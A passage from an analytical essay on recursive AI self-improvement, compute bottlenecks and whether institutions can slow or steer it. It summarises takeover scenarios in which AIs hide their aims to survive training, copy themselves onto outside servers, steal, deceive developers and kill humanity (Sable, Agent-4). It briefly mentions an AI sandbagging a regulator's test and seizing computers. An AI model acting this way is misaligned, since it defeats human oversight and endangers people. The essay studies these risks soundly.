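| Value of A after | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIs supply the research effort | 1.8 | 4 | 16 | runs away | – |
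| The same, with half the computing power | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 4 | 64 |
| Strict bottleneck, full computing power | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4 | 7.6 |

After four years, the software is equally good in the second and third cases, so no one could tell from its quality alone which case would explode four years later and which would go on slowing down. The growth rates do differ, because growth has risen from 25 to 50 per cent a year in the second case and fallen from 50 to 25 per cent in the third.

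Under the strict bottleneck, A can keep growing at a steady percentage rate only if C keeps growing too. A's long-run growth rate is λ/β times that of C, which is twice C's rate with these numbers. If chip makers and investors double C every year, A eventually quadruples every year. If they stop adding chips, A's growth rate falls towards zero. So in this case investors and regulators set the pace for as long as the process lasts.

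In an intermediate case, AIs do all the research but λ is smaller than β. A then never runs away and still depends on the chip supply, but each increase in C has a larger effect than before. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.75, A's long-run growth rate is twice that of C, whereas under the strict bottleneck it would be two-thirds of C's.

As in Bostrom's 18-month example, the infinity is an artefact of the model. The important question is how far A rises before something the equation omits slows it.

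### Can researchers replace computing power?

The toy model's first and third cases are extremes. In between, more researchers can partly make up for less computing power, for instance by designing experiments more carefully or choosing which ones to skip. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and a very large amount of one can make up for a fixed supply of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce one eventually limits progress.

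A hypothetical laboratory has one unit each of computing power and research labour, and the two count equally. AI then raises research labour a hundredfold while computing power stays the same. If σ is 2, total research effort rises about thirtyfold. If σ is 0.5, it nearly doubles, and no amount of research labour could more than double it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for the leading AI companies and worked out what it implies for an explosion driven by software alone, with computing power held fixed. If computing power and researchers are substitutes, an explosion requires λ to exceed β, as in the toy model. If they are complements, it requires β to be below zero, meaning that ideas get easier to find as research goes on. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers could then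 have produced an explosion without help from AI.

The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek in various years between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, that suggests one can substitute for the other.

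They did use far more, and the first version of the analysis gives a σ of 2.58. But the largest models were also growing, so an experiment near the frontier needed increasing amounts of computing power. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that counts how many near-frontier experiments a company can afford. Each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The model does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

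So the two specifications give different answers on whether a software explosion is plausible. The estimate from the first is also uncertain. Its σ drops below 1, to 0.89, when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing power differently. When they use only data from 2020 onwards, σ is 1.49, with a margin of error that easily includes 1.

The second version has a different weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training its models, a ratio taken from a 2024 news report about OpenAI. The analysis then uses training computing to help explain research computing per employee, which they had calculated from training computing, so the close fit is not very surprising. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed a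 lot over the years.

Better data might not settle the matter, because companies have only ever employed human researchers in large numbers. The analysis assumes that AIs would be no better than people at predicting full-scale results from small experiments. If they were much better, the same machines could run many more useful experiments. The severity of the bottleneck could therefore depend on how well the AI makes these predictions, which can't be inferred from any of the 27 observations.

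### The state of the argument in 2023

Assuming that computing power stays fixed makes sense over a few months, but over ten years people can build more chips, power stations and everything else, unless something stops them. Economists had already argued about what might stop them, though they were mostly concerned with growth in the world economy rather than AI capability. An AI could become extraordinarily capable in a laboratory while the economy grew at its usual rate.

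In spring 2023, the economist Matt Clancy and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu discussed in *The Great Inflection?* what would happen if AI could do most or all of the tasks that people do. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the usual rate for at least a decade. Besiroglu put the chance that it would follow at 65 per cent, and Clancy put it at 10 to 20 per cent.

Clancy compared invention to an assembly line. If machines take over half the tasks and do them instantly, the line still moves at the speed of the slowest remaining worker. The displaced workers can retrain and help with the other half, which then takes half as long. But if automation frees 1 per cent of the workforce each year and inventions also become 1 per cent harder each year, the two effects cancel out and growth stays steady. He thought this fit the twentieth century reasonably well, when machines took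 over an enormous amount of work and American growth stayed at around 2 per cent. Growth would explode only if automation became much faster or machines took over every task.

Besiroglu replied that AI could take over many tasks at once, and that investors would target whichever tasks were holding up the rest. He thought Clancy's argument held only if AI remained unable to do a large share of tasks, perhaps a quarter or more. He also pointed out that a bottleneck can merely delay growth, since all the earlier improvements take effect together once someone automates the last slow task.

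Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, worked out how large these effects could be. They defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30 per cent in a year. If AI does nine-tenths of all tasks at almost no cost, and σ between tasks is 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. Removing nine-tenths of the work raises output tenfold, the maximum under Thorstad's bottleneck argument, and moving all workers to the remaining tenth raises it tenfold again. But if humans keep a quarter of the tasks and σ is a third, the same formula gives only an eightfold rise, which need not be explosive if it takes several decades.

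They considered nine objections to explosive growth. On regulation, they accepted that a government could restrict large training runs, forbid AI to work unsupervised in courts and hospitals, or use copyright law to cut off training data. They thought this had become easier than a decade earlier, because advanced AI now depended on huge data centres that nobody could hide. But they expected states to want the technology for military reasons, and its economic value to give everyone else a strong motive to evade the rules. They expected regulation of AI to resemble the control of nuclear weapons, which is only partly effective, more than the much tighter regulation of nuclear power.

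They also thought restrictions would become harder to enforce every year. Research on computer vision suggested that the computing power needed for a given result halved every 9 to 16 months. If that continued for ten years, a developer could match today's restricted system with between a 180th and a 10,000th of the computing power, and a rule about large data centres would miss it. They cited Britain's attempt to keep its industrial machinery to itself as a historical example. From the 1780s to the 1840s, workers and blueprints slipped abroad despite export and emigration bans, until Parliament gave up and repealed the bans.

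Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that regulation was unlikely to block explosive growth, but they were asking whether governments could hold growth near its historical rate for several decades. A regulator who delayed a self-improving AI by five years would fail that test, and might still have changed what kind of AI it became. The British example is also less discouraging when computing power is the scarce resource. A mechanic could carry the design of a spinning machine abroad in his head. Data centres are too large to smuggle, although somebody could smuggle out the software that runs in them.

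The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and towns and cities cover only about 1.5 per cent of habitable land. On these figures, world output could grow roughly a hundredfold before land or energy limited it, even with no gain in efficiency. At 30 per cent a year that would take less than eighteen years, so these limits permit explosive growth but would end it fairly soon. Growth also depends on how fast people can build capital. China sustained growth of about 10 per cent a year and once managed about 15, which is half the rate explosive growth would need.

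These calculations cover how much sunlight and land exist, but not how quickly anyone can use them. A developer who wants to cover a valley with solar panels needs the owner's agreement, a grid connection and a permit. In practice, a shortage of permits would hold back construction just as a shortage of land would, but Erdil and Besiroglu treated physical and legal limits as separate objections and judged each unlikely to be decisive.

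Even if each objection to explosive growth is unlikely to hold, the chance that at least one does can be high. Erdil and Besiroglu warned against calculating that chance by multiplying probabilities as if the objections were independent, since many depend on the same elasticity. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and said nobody should hold that estimate with much confidence.

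### How long each round takes

In the toy model, the software improves continuously. Real developers improve it in rounds, designing, training and testing each system before using it to help develop the next. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and argues that earlier models had neglected it.

Ord distinguishes two kinds of very fast growth. Growth is super-exponential if it eventually overtakes every exponential curve, and singular if it reaches infinity by a particular date. In the usual equation, where A rises at a rate proportional to some power of itself, any growth faster than exponential is also singular. Ord shows that this isn't true of every equation. If A instead rises at a rate proportional to A times its logarithm, it outgrows every exponential but never reaches infinity. That could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number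 of researchers grew.

The distinction matters much more once development happens in rounds. A finite number of rounds, each with a finite gain, can't add up to infinity, however large the gains are. Ord proves that singular growth requires A to grow without limit as the rounds continue, and the rounds to shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. They fit if each round takes half as long as the last, but not if the hundredth takes a hundredth as long as the first, the thousandth a thousandth, and so on.

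Ord thinks developers are very unlikely to be able to keep shortening the rounds of improvement forever. A successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades to develop. Improving the way a model trains takes months, while an AI can rewrite the tools and instructions around a model in seconds. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements early unless the slower loops also make progress.

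He therefore thinks an explosion might go through several phases. Progress would start at the exponential rate that human researchers can manage, then speed up as AIs take over and the rounds get shorter. When the rounds can't get any shorter, progress would settle into a much faster exponential. Finally it would level off at a limit, which might be set by the hardware, the training data or the general approach, and might be far below the best intelligence physically possible.

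Removing the infinity from the toy model only delays rapid growth. If each round in the explosive version lasts six months, A is about 18 after four years, instead of infinite, and about 1,700 after six. The continuous version reaches 1,000 after 3.9 years, so working in rounds delays a thousandfold gain by about two years. On safety, Ord makes the related point that even if AI only made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, people would have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

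Society could slow the process by lengthening generation time, an option that doesn't appear in the original equation. If a law required another six months of testing before each new version could start work on the next, the eight rounds that took four years would take eight years, even with unlimited chips. Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the two main stages of training.

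Ord also questions what A measures. In most of these models it stands for efficiency, so an explosion in A means a vast number of AI researchers that each need little computing power but aren't necessarily any cleverer than the first. Ord calls this a "labour explosion". He thinks it may be a lower bound, since those researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. But he notes that unlimited computing power might not help with work that nobody knows how to score automatically, because much recent progress came from training AIs on problems with checkable answers.

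Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in their survey. Systems that improve themselves do best when something reliable, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests, can judge the results, and worst when they have to rely on their own evaluations. An earlier obstacle is choosing what is worth working on. If an AI still needs people for that choice, human judgement is another input that might run short, and buying more chips would not supply it.

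### Fifteen per cent per point

In September 2026, nine researchers, including Whitfill and Wu, tried to measure whether the feedback was already strong enough for AI progress to speed itself up. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" when stating their result, because people use it for too many different things. They ask about self-sustaining acceleration, which they define as AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training computing. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, a narrower meaning than Good's.

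They also distinguish automating research from accelerating it. Even if AI could do everything human researchers do at the same cost, companies might still employ people because of regulation or habit. Full automation would not guarantee acceleration if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough, or if one input slowed the rest.

Under their condition, self-sustaining acceleration requires that a 1 per cent improvement in the software raise the speed of further improvement by more than 1 per cent, counting every route by which one affects the other. This percentage response is called an elasticity. In the toy model, it has two parts. Existing software helps directly with finding the next improvement, which contributes 1−β, or 0.5. Better software also increases AI research effort, which contributes λ, or 1. The total is 1.5, so progress accelerates. The strict bottleneck removes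 the second part and leaves 0.5, so progress slows down.

To apply this to real companies, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities, whose product must exceed 1:

- **The return to research.** This is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and it corresponds to λ/β in the toy model. They estimate that both roughly tripled each year, so they put it at 1.
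- **The effect of better AI on research effort.** They have almost no direct evidence for this.
- **The effect of better software on AI capability.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many different tests, and get a value of about 6.5.

The unknown quantity therefore has to be more than 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15. This means one extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by that much.

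Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate of the real figure, starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its first coding agent. There was no conclusive evidence then that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and in a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. This averages 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold. Reaching the threshold over the same period would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. They conclude that feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but that it seems to be getting stronger.

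The fourfold figure is probably too high, as they acknowledge, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. It also concerns engineers' own work, while research depends on computing power as well as labour. Both reasons strengthen the conclusion. But the 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the latest of the 16 points may have added much more than the first. The engineers were also describing Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points come from a different model's score.

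The threshold is at least as uncertain. The tripling of software efficiency comes from a 2024 study, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold growth a year. Using that figure in their formula, with everything else unchanged, raises the return to research to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent. The 9 per cent estimate would then exceed the threshold, meaning that self-sustaining acceleration had already begun. The threshold could just as easily be higher. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

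"Not yet" is therefore a reasonable best guess, but the evidence for it is weak. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough and list figures that companies could publish to improve it, such as how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents. Even the division of computing between experiments and training is in dispute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research used a third as much computing as training, but by a later estimate, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs.

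Ord also cautions that an elasticity above 1 shows that progress is speeding up today but can't show whether this will continue, since a process may be strong at first and weak later, or the reverse. Cunningham and colleagues accept this and describe how a "growth spurt" could end. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts the compute for that process to zero, the total falls by half and then stops falling.

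They also think AI may accelerate narrowly. It could keep getting better at optimising code, where a computer can check every result, without getting much better at running a business or a laboratory. The feedback needs only the ability to optimise code. Such an acceleration might leave the economy almost unchanged for a while, and most people would have little reason to notice it.

### When society is part of the loop

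A limit on computing power might restrain AI progress for less time than the toy model suggests. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many recent improvements in AI software work best in very large training runs. If this is inherent to software, progress will stall soon after the supply of chips stops growing, because training runs will be too small to benefit much from new ideas. But researchers may have found such improvements because they expected ever larger computers and looked for ways to use them. Under a lasting limit, people or AIs would have strong reason to look for methods that work well on small machines. A government that froze the chip supply could therefore slow progress sharply at first, but less over time.

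Better AI also increases the supply of chips, because it brings in revenue or attracts investment that the company spends on more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to their model, along with a similar one for data. They leave it out of their main estimate because it works more slowly, but it means a chip shortage can ease as AI improves.

In the toy model with a strict bottleneck, software (A) improves slowly because computing power (C) is fixed. If C instead rises with A, and a 1 per cent improvement in software brings in more than half a per cent of extra computing power, A again grows explosively, with the same invented values of λ and β. The bottleneck remains, since more thinking still can't replace chips. Progress explodes because customers and lenders keep paying for more chips and chip makers keep producing them.

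In that version, aggregate social behaviour causes the explosion. Two societies with the same AI could have very different futures if investors in one responded to each improvement with 0.6 per cent more computing power and investors in the other with only 0.4 per cent. The response could also weaken without anyone intending it. The computing power used to train AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and Cunningham and colleagues note that it can't keep outgrowing the economy that pays for it. So far, investors have financed most of the spending in expectation of future revenue, and if they became less optimistic, spending could fall faster than any law could reduce it.

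### Strategy, theft, persuasion and politics

Economic models can include a cut in the supply of chips, but they don't explain why a government or town would make one. Cunningham and colleagues discuss politics separately from their equations. They report that local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years totalled $85 billion. They think barriers like these could stop an acceleration that was technically possible. In the toy model, these barriers appear only as a lower C, which someone has to put in by hand. The equations show how much the timing of such a cut can matter, but predicting the timing would require a theory of when people become alarmed.

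The models also leave out strategy. Companies in the models react to prices, but real companies also react to each other and to what they expect governments to do. Two companies that would both prefer to slow down might both speed up because neither trusts the other. If a regulator announced that it would step in once research productivity rose by 15 per cent per index point, a company at 14 per cent would have a good reason to change its measurements to stay below the threshold. An AI that understood the rule might deliberately underperform on the test, which was one of Yudkowsky's concerns about gradual progress. The data that Cunningham and colleagues ask for would come from the organisations that have the most to gain from the results.

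A rival that steals the software at the end of the toy model's third year gets an A of 16 without doing any of the research. If it has the same computing power as the first company, it too is a year away from the runaway point. A government that had spent three years negotiating limits with the first company would have to start again with the second, perhaps in another country. An AI might also take over other people's computers. If that doubled C, the last year would shrink to six months. In both cases, someone using the formula would get the right date only if they already knew about the theft.

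Persuasion would affect the supply of chips much as revenue would. An AI that was good at writing planning applications, reassuring residents or advising a minister could obtain more computing power without selling anything, and a better AI would presumably obtain more. An economist could add this to the equations as another route from A to C, but nobody has estimated how strong it is. Under the strict bottleneck, persuasion and revenue together could make growth run away even if neither was strong enough by itself. The people who controlled the chips would still decide whether an explosion happened, but the AI's advice might influence their decision.

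## 2025 to 2026: whether institutions slow AI, steer it or lose their hold

In the economic models, society mostly supplies chips and money. Courts, hospitals, employers and voters also affect what an AI can do, but the equations leave them out. Several works published in 2025 were mainly about these institutions, and they reached different conclusions about whether institutions would keep any control over a self-improving AI.

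### Four stages, each with its own speed

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that human institutions would still shape the course of AI. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. Such technologies can transform a society, but they take decades to do so, and people's decisions affect the outcome.

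Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns a method into a product. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use it, and diffusion is its spread through society, which may require new laws, new habits and changes in how firms are organised. Each stage has its own speed limits, so faster invention need not speed up the other three.

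Their medical example is a sepsis prediction tool made by the American software company Epic. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. After failures like this, hospitals and regulators have good reason to test the next tool slowly, however capable it is.

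Outside medicine, the delay often comes from the way people organise work. Electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they trained and managed workers. In 1998, More had made a similar argument about office computers. Narayanan and Kapoor add that some learning has to happen in the real world. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not safely put thousands of cars that still drove badly on the road to learn.

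Figures on the use of AI fit this account fairly well. A survey found that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it was used in between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. According to the US Census Bureau, about 18 per cent of American firms used AI in November 2025 and about 22 per cent in July 2026. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach 50 per cent in early 2031. That date is rough because adoption often speeds up after a slow start. The bureau also counts a firm that occasionally drafts an email with a chatbot the same as one that has rebuilt its business around AI.

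Institutions can steer a technology as well as slow it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four American companies that worked on self-driving cars. Waymo had the strongest safety record and became the leader. Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber sold its self-driving unit. They think safety partly explains these results. The comparison is useful for products that operate in public, where a crash makes the news and an official can withdraw a licence. It is less useful for military AI, which they leave out of their analysis.

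Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute that greater capability must bring greater power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. They expect AI capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, but people can limit what a capable system may do by restricting its access to other computers, monitoring it and installing automatic cut-offs. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are wrong about persuasion, their case for control is much weaker, because AI could persuade the people who run the safeguards.

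### Adoption inside a few laboratories

Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if people could speed up progress in AI methods without limit, because they expect most benefits and risks to come from using AI, not developing it. Alexander, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, was surprised that they gave recursive self-improvement so little space. In September 2025, they replied in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that an AI cannot remove outside limits by redesigning itself.

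Recursive self-improvement needs only the few companies that build the most advanced AI to use it in their own research, so it does not depend on adoption by hospitals, factories or other firms. These companies face much lower barriers because their staff understand the tools, a failed experiment harms no patient, and they do not usually need a licence to let an AI run tests in their own data centres. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) forecasts that each leading laboratory's effective workforce will grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, nearly all of it AI.

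Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes an analysis of why progress at Anthropic had accelerated, by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this guess because it relies on private data and on Anthropic's own measure of capability. If it is even roughly right, AI was speeding up AI research while most American firms did not use AI at all.

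Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* separates how quickly the models improve from how quickly society changes as a result, two questions that people often confuse. The Census figures are good evidence of how quickly society changes but almost no evidence of how quickly the models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about hospitals even if a laboratory were going through an intelligence explosion.

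Narayanan gave a fuller answer in September 2026, in response to an Anthropic chart showing how much of the company's research AI was leading. He argued that handing tasks to an AI is a long way from automating a whole process, and that even automating the process does not guarantee faster progress. AI already wrote nearly all the code for many software teams, but they still needed engineers and released products only moderately faster. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. He also worries that researchers who consult similar models will come up with similar ideas, so that the field discovers less even though each person produces more.

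The software teams are evidence that automating most of a job can leave a bottleneck in the rest of it. But they had to satisfy customers and maintain old products, and a laboratory trying to improve a test score has fewer such demands. The work between tasks also preserves human influence only while people do it better than AI or insist on doing it anyway.

Narayanan's view has shifted somewhat. In 2025 he and Kapoor applied their argument to self-improving AI as well, though they acknowledged in a footnote to their guide that they were more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement was achieved. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He told his audience he was not losing sleep over the prospect. In September he wrote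 that people could lose control of AI if it reached "full" recursive self-improvement, with no human left in the process. He suggested that regulators target that closed loop instead of limiting computing power.

He still thought the bottlenecks were external and such a loop need not produce superintelligence. As recently as May 2026, he and Kapoor had written in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that governments should make society more resilient instead of taking extraordinary powers over AI. So he has not adopted the indifference claim, but he now identifies a stage of AI development at which society could lose its influence, and he wants people to act before then.

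His original argument also has a gap. If most risks come from deployment, an AI in a laboratory should be fairly safe until somebody decides to release it, but an AI that copied itself onto outside computers would bypass that decision. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize this possibility and rely on security measures to prevent it. Prevention would then depend on the laboratory's own security team, and the slow pace of change in hospitals and factories would help little.

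### From borrowed servers to independence

Yudkowsky has spent much of his career arguing that such measures would fail. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, who runs the institute Yudkowsky founded, claim that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Developers train an AI until it behaves well, but they cannot choose or read the goals it acquires in training. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence with almost any goals other than those its developers wanted would pursue them using the matter and energy that people need to live.

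The middle of the book is a story about an AI called Sable, built by an invented company called Galvanic. At first Sable depends on people for everything. It becomes independent in roughly these steps:

1. Galvanic owns the computers and can retrain Sable or switch it off. Sable hides its aims and behaves in ways that let them survive further training.
2. Sable copies itself onto computers that Galvanic does not control. It obtains money, some of it by theft, and uses it to get more computing power.
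3. It pays, persuades or tricks people into doing what it cannot yet do, including laboratory work.
4. It releases an engineered disease that causes cancer. The survivors need AI to find treatments and robots to replace lost workers, so they willingly hand over more computers and machinery.
5. Sable can now keep itself running without people. It makes itself far more intelligent and develops technology that it can expand without human help, and humanity dies as a result.

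Human institutions take part in the first four steps by renting out the servers, running the laboratory and approving the new data centres. More and Hanson thought that needing so many people would hold an AI back. In this scenario, the AI makes people need it more than it needs them, and their institutions then speed it up. This is a serious answer to the claim that an AI's dependence on people guarantees human control. But every step has to succeed, and a suspicious bank, a careful technician or a good security team could expose the plan in the early ones.

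Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer Sable's story as a forecast, because they think we can predict where superintelligence will lead but not how it will get there. They compare this to an ice cube in hot water. Anyone can predict that it will melt, but nobody can predict the path of each molecule.

This is close to the explanatory reading of the indifference claim, since facts about investors and elections might change how events unfold without changing the outcome. It also implies the causal reading. A society that built Sable would die whether it trusted the AI or feared it. The weakness of the comparison is that people are sure about ice because they have often seen it melt and know why it does, while nobody has observed a superintelligence. Confidence about superintelligence has to come from the argument about goals and from the assumption that no one can stop the AI in time.

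Yudkowsky and Soares put all their hope in political action beforehand because they think safety methods would have to work on the first real attempt. Researchers can test a method on an AI that is too weak to escape, but they cannot safely test it on one that is strong enough, which may behave differently. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach once it has launched. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, courts and companies will not have the useful middle period that Narayanan and Kapoor are counting on for them to learn from their mistakes.

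The book therefore calls for an international ban on developing superintelligence. Governments would jointly supervise collections of advanced chips, even one as small as nine of the best chips of 2024. They would also ban publishing research that makes AI more efficient, since better methods would let developers use fewer chips. States that signed would have to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by force.

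This is a striking change for Yudkowsky, who had long dismissed plans that need everyone to cooperate and preferred that a small team build a safe AI first. By 2025 he no longer believed any team knew how to do that, which left only the kind of strategy he had once rejected. His view of what happens after takeoff has changed much less. He and Soares think governments could do a great deal before a superintelligence exists and almost nothing afterwards, and the indifference claim is consistent with both views.

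### A committee vote in October 2027

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, tells a similar story with specific dates and two endings. By the time it appeared, Kokotajlo had pushed his own median estimate back to 2028, so the dates are best treated as illustrative.

In the scenario, an American company called OpenBrain uses each AI to speed up work on the next. By September 2027 it is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each of which thinks roughly fifty times faster than a person. The copies do about a year of work every week. A Chinese rival is about two months behind. OpenBrain's staff then find evidence, though not proof, that Agent-4 is deceiving them and plans to build a successor that serves its own goals. In October somebody leaks the evidence to the press, the public is furious, and a small committee of company leaders and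 government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

The two endings split at that vote. In one, the committee fears losing to China and continues after some quick fixes. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which is loyal to Agent-4. People still have a lot of formal power. They could vote to shut the system down, and they sign the laws, the military contracts and the permits for new robot factories. But they increasingly rely on Agent-5's advice for these decisions, and that advice, though excellent, serves Agent-4's aims. Once the robots can maintain the economy, the AIs no longer need human approval, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone.

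In the other ending, the committee slows down. It brings in outside researchers and restricts the channel through which Agent-4's copies share thoughts that people cannot read. The researchers catch Agent-4 lying and shut it down. OpenBrain then goes back to older models and builds new ones that reason in plain language that people can follow. The American government brings rival companies' computing power into the project to preserve its lead, and later its AIs negotiate a settlement with China's. Humans survive and become very rich, but the committee has enormous power over everybody else. AI 2027 does not recommend this course, which it says takes dangerous risks of its own.

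In *AI 2027*, a human vote decides the outcome even after AI has taken over most of the research, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the indifference claim. In the first ending, the same vote a year later would change nothing, because Agent-5 would be running too much of the country. On this account, society's influence lasts into recursive self-improvement but not for long, and a small group of people holds much of it.

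Society still influences the people in that room. There might be no vote without the leak and the public anger, and slowing down would be an easier choice if a rival were not two months behind. Press freedom, rivalry between states and the personalities on one committee all help determine the outcome. But nobody could forecast the vote from a theory of markets or public opinion, so social causes might matter enormously without being much use for prediction.

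Before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), a year-by-year forecast of AI. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's guide, his predictions about the technology were "eerily accurate", but those about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has conceded. One essay is a small sample, but it suggests that someone can forecast AI capability well and still misjudge how society will respond. *AI 2027* relies on forecasts of both.

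Some critics reject both the book and the scenario because neither describes anything that has happened. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) wrote that nobody had seen an AI improve itself in a sustained way. He added that spending on AI research had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, while yearly gains on a well-known knowledge test had fallen from 16.1 points to 3.6. The test figures are weak evidence, since scores cannot exceed 100 and gains have to shrink as models approach that limit. His point that nobody had seen sustained self-improvement was reasonable in November 2025, when humans still directed nearly all the research, but METR's findings at Anthropic have made it less so. He also argues that talk of superintelligence distracts people from the power that a few companies already have. The two concerns can overlap, since the slowest of the disaster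 scenarios published that year was about such power.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without a sudden takeover if ordinary progress in AI continues for long enough. No AI has to escape, plan a coup or improve itself explosively.

Their argument starts with why institutions serve people. Some of the reasons are formal, since people vote, own shares and choose what to buy. Institutions also depend on people. A company needs workers and customers, so it has to pay wages and sell things that people want. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and it struggles to rule people who refuse to cooperate. Even a culture needs people to repeat its stories and hold its beliefs, so ideas that ruin everyone who holds them tend not to last.

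AI can remove these dependencies one at a time. A firm replaces some of its staff because AI is cheaper, and its competitors have to follow. As wages shrink, people make up less of the market, and more firms sell to other automated firms. The government eventually collects most of its revenue from companies that own AI, and it can use AI for policing, administration and war. People spend more time with AI companions and AI-made entertainment, and AI systems increasingly influence which ideas spread.

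Automation can weaken people's bargaining power even if they keep the legal right to strike. Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages and on what workers buy. If half of all workers strike, it loses 40 per cent of its revenue and has to negotiate. If automation reduces that share to 5 per cent, the same strike costs the government 2.5 per cent of its revenue, and it has much less reason to negotiate.

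Kulveit and colleagues think the losses would reinforce one another. Automated companies would have the money to lobby for laws that suit them, and those laws would help them grow. A country that tried to protect human jobs might fall behind countries that did not. People might notice and object, but they would have to act through the economy, the state or the culture, which would all depend on them less.

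Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, uses economic history to reach a similar conclusion. He argues that governments and the rich accepted public education, welfare and democracy partly because production and military strength depended on large numbers of people. Once AI and robots can supply both, the elite would have reason to undo these reforms and no reason to support a basic income for people who had lost their jobs. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but extremely bad outcome. In his scenario, some humans remain firmly in charge of the AI, but the rest of humanity has no power over those humans.

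In these accounts, social forces are as strong as ever, because competition, lobbying and rivalry between states drive the whole process. As in Alexander's ascended economy, an economist could still explain most of what happens after most people had lost the ability to change it.

### Ownership and votes

The natural objection is that people can have power without working. Shareholders control companies they don't work for, and pensioners are influential in most democracies although few of them have jobs. If humans own the AI companies and elect the governments, they could let AI do all the work and live on the proceeds.

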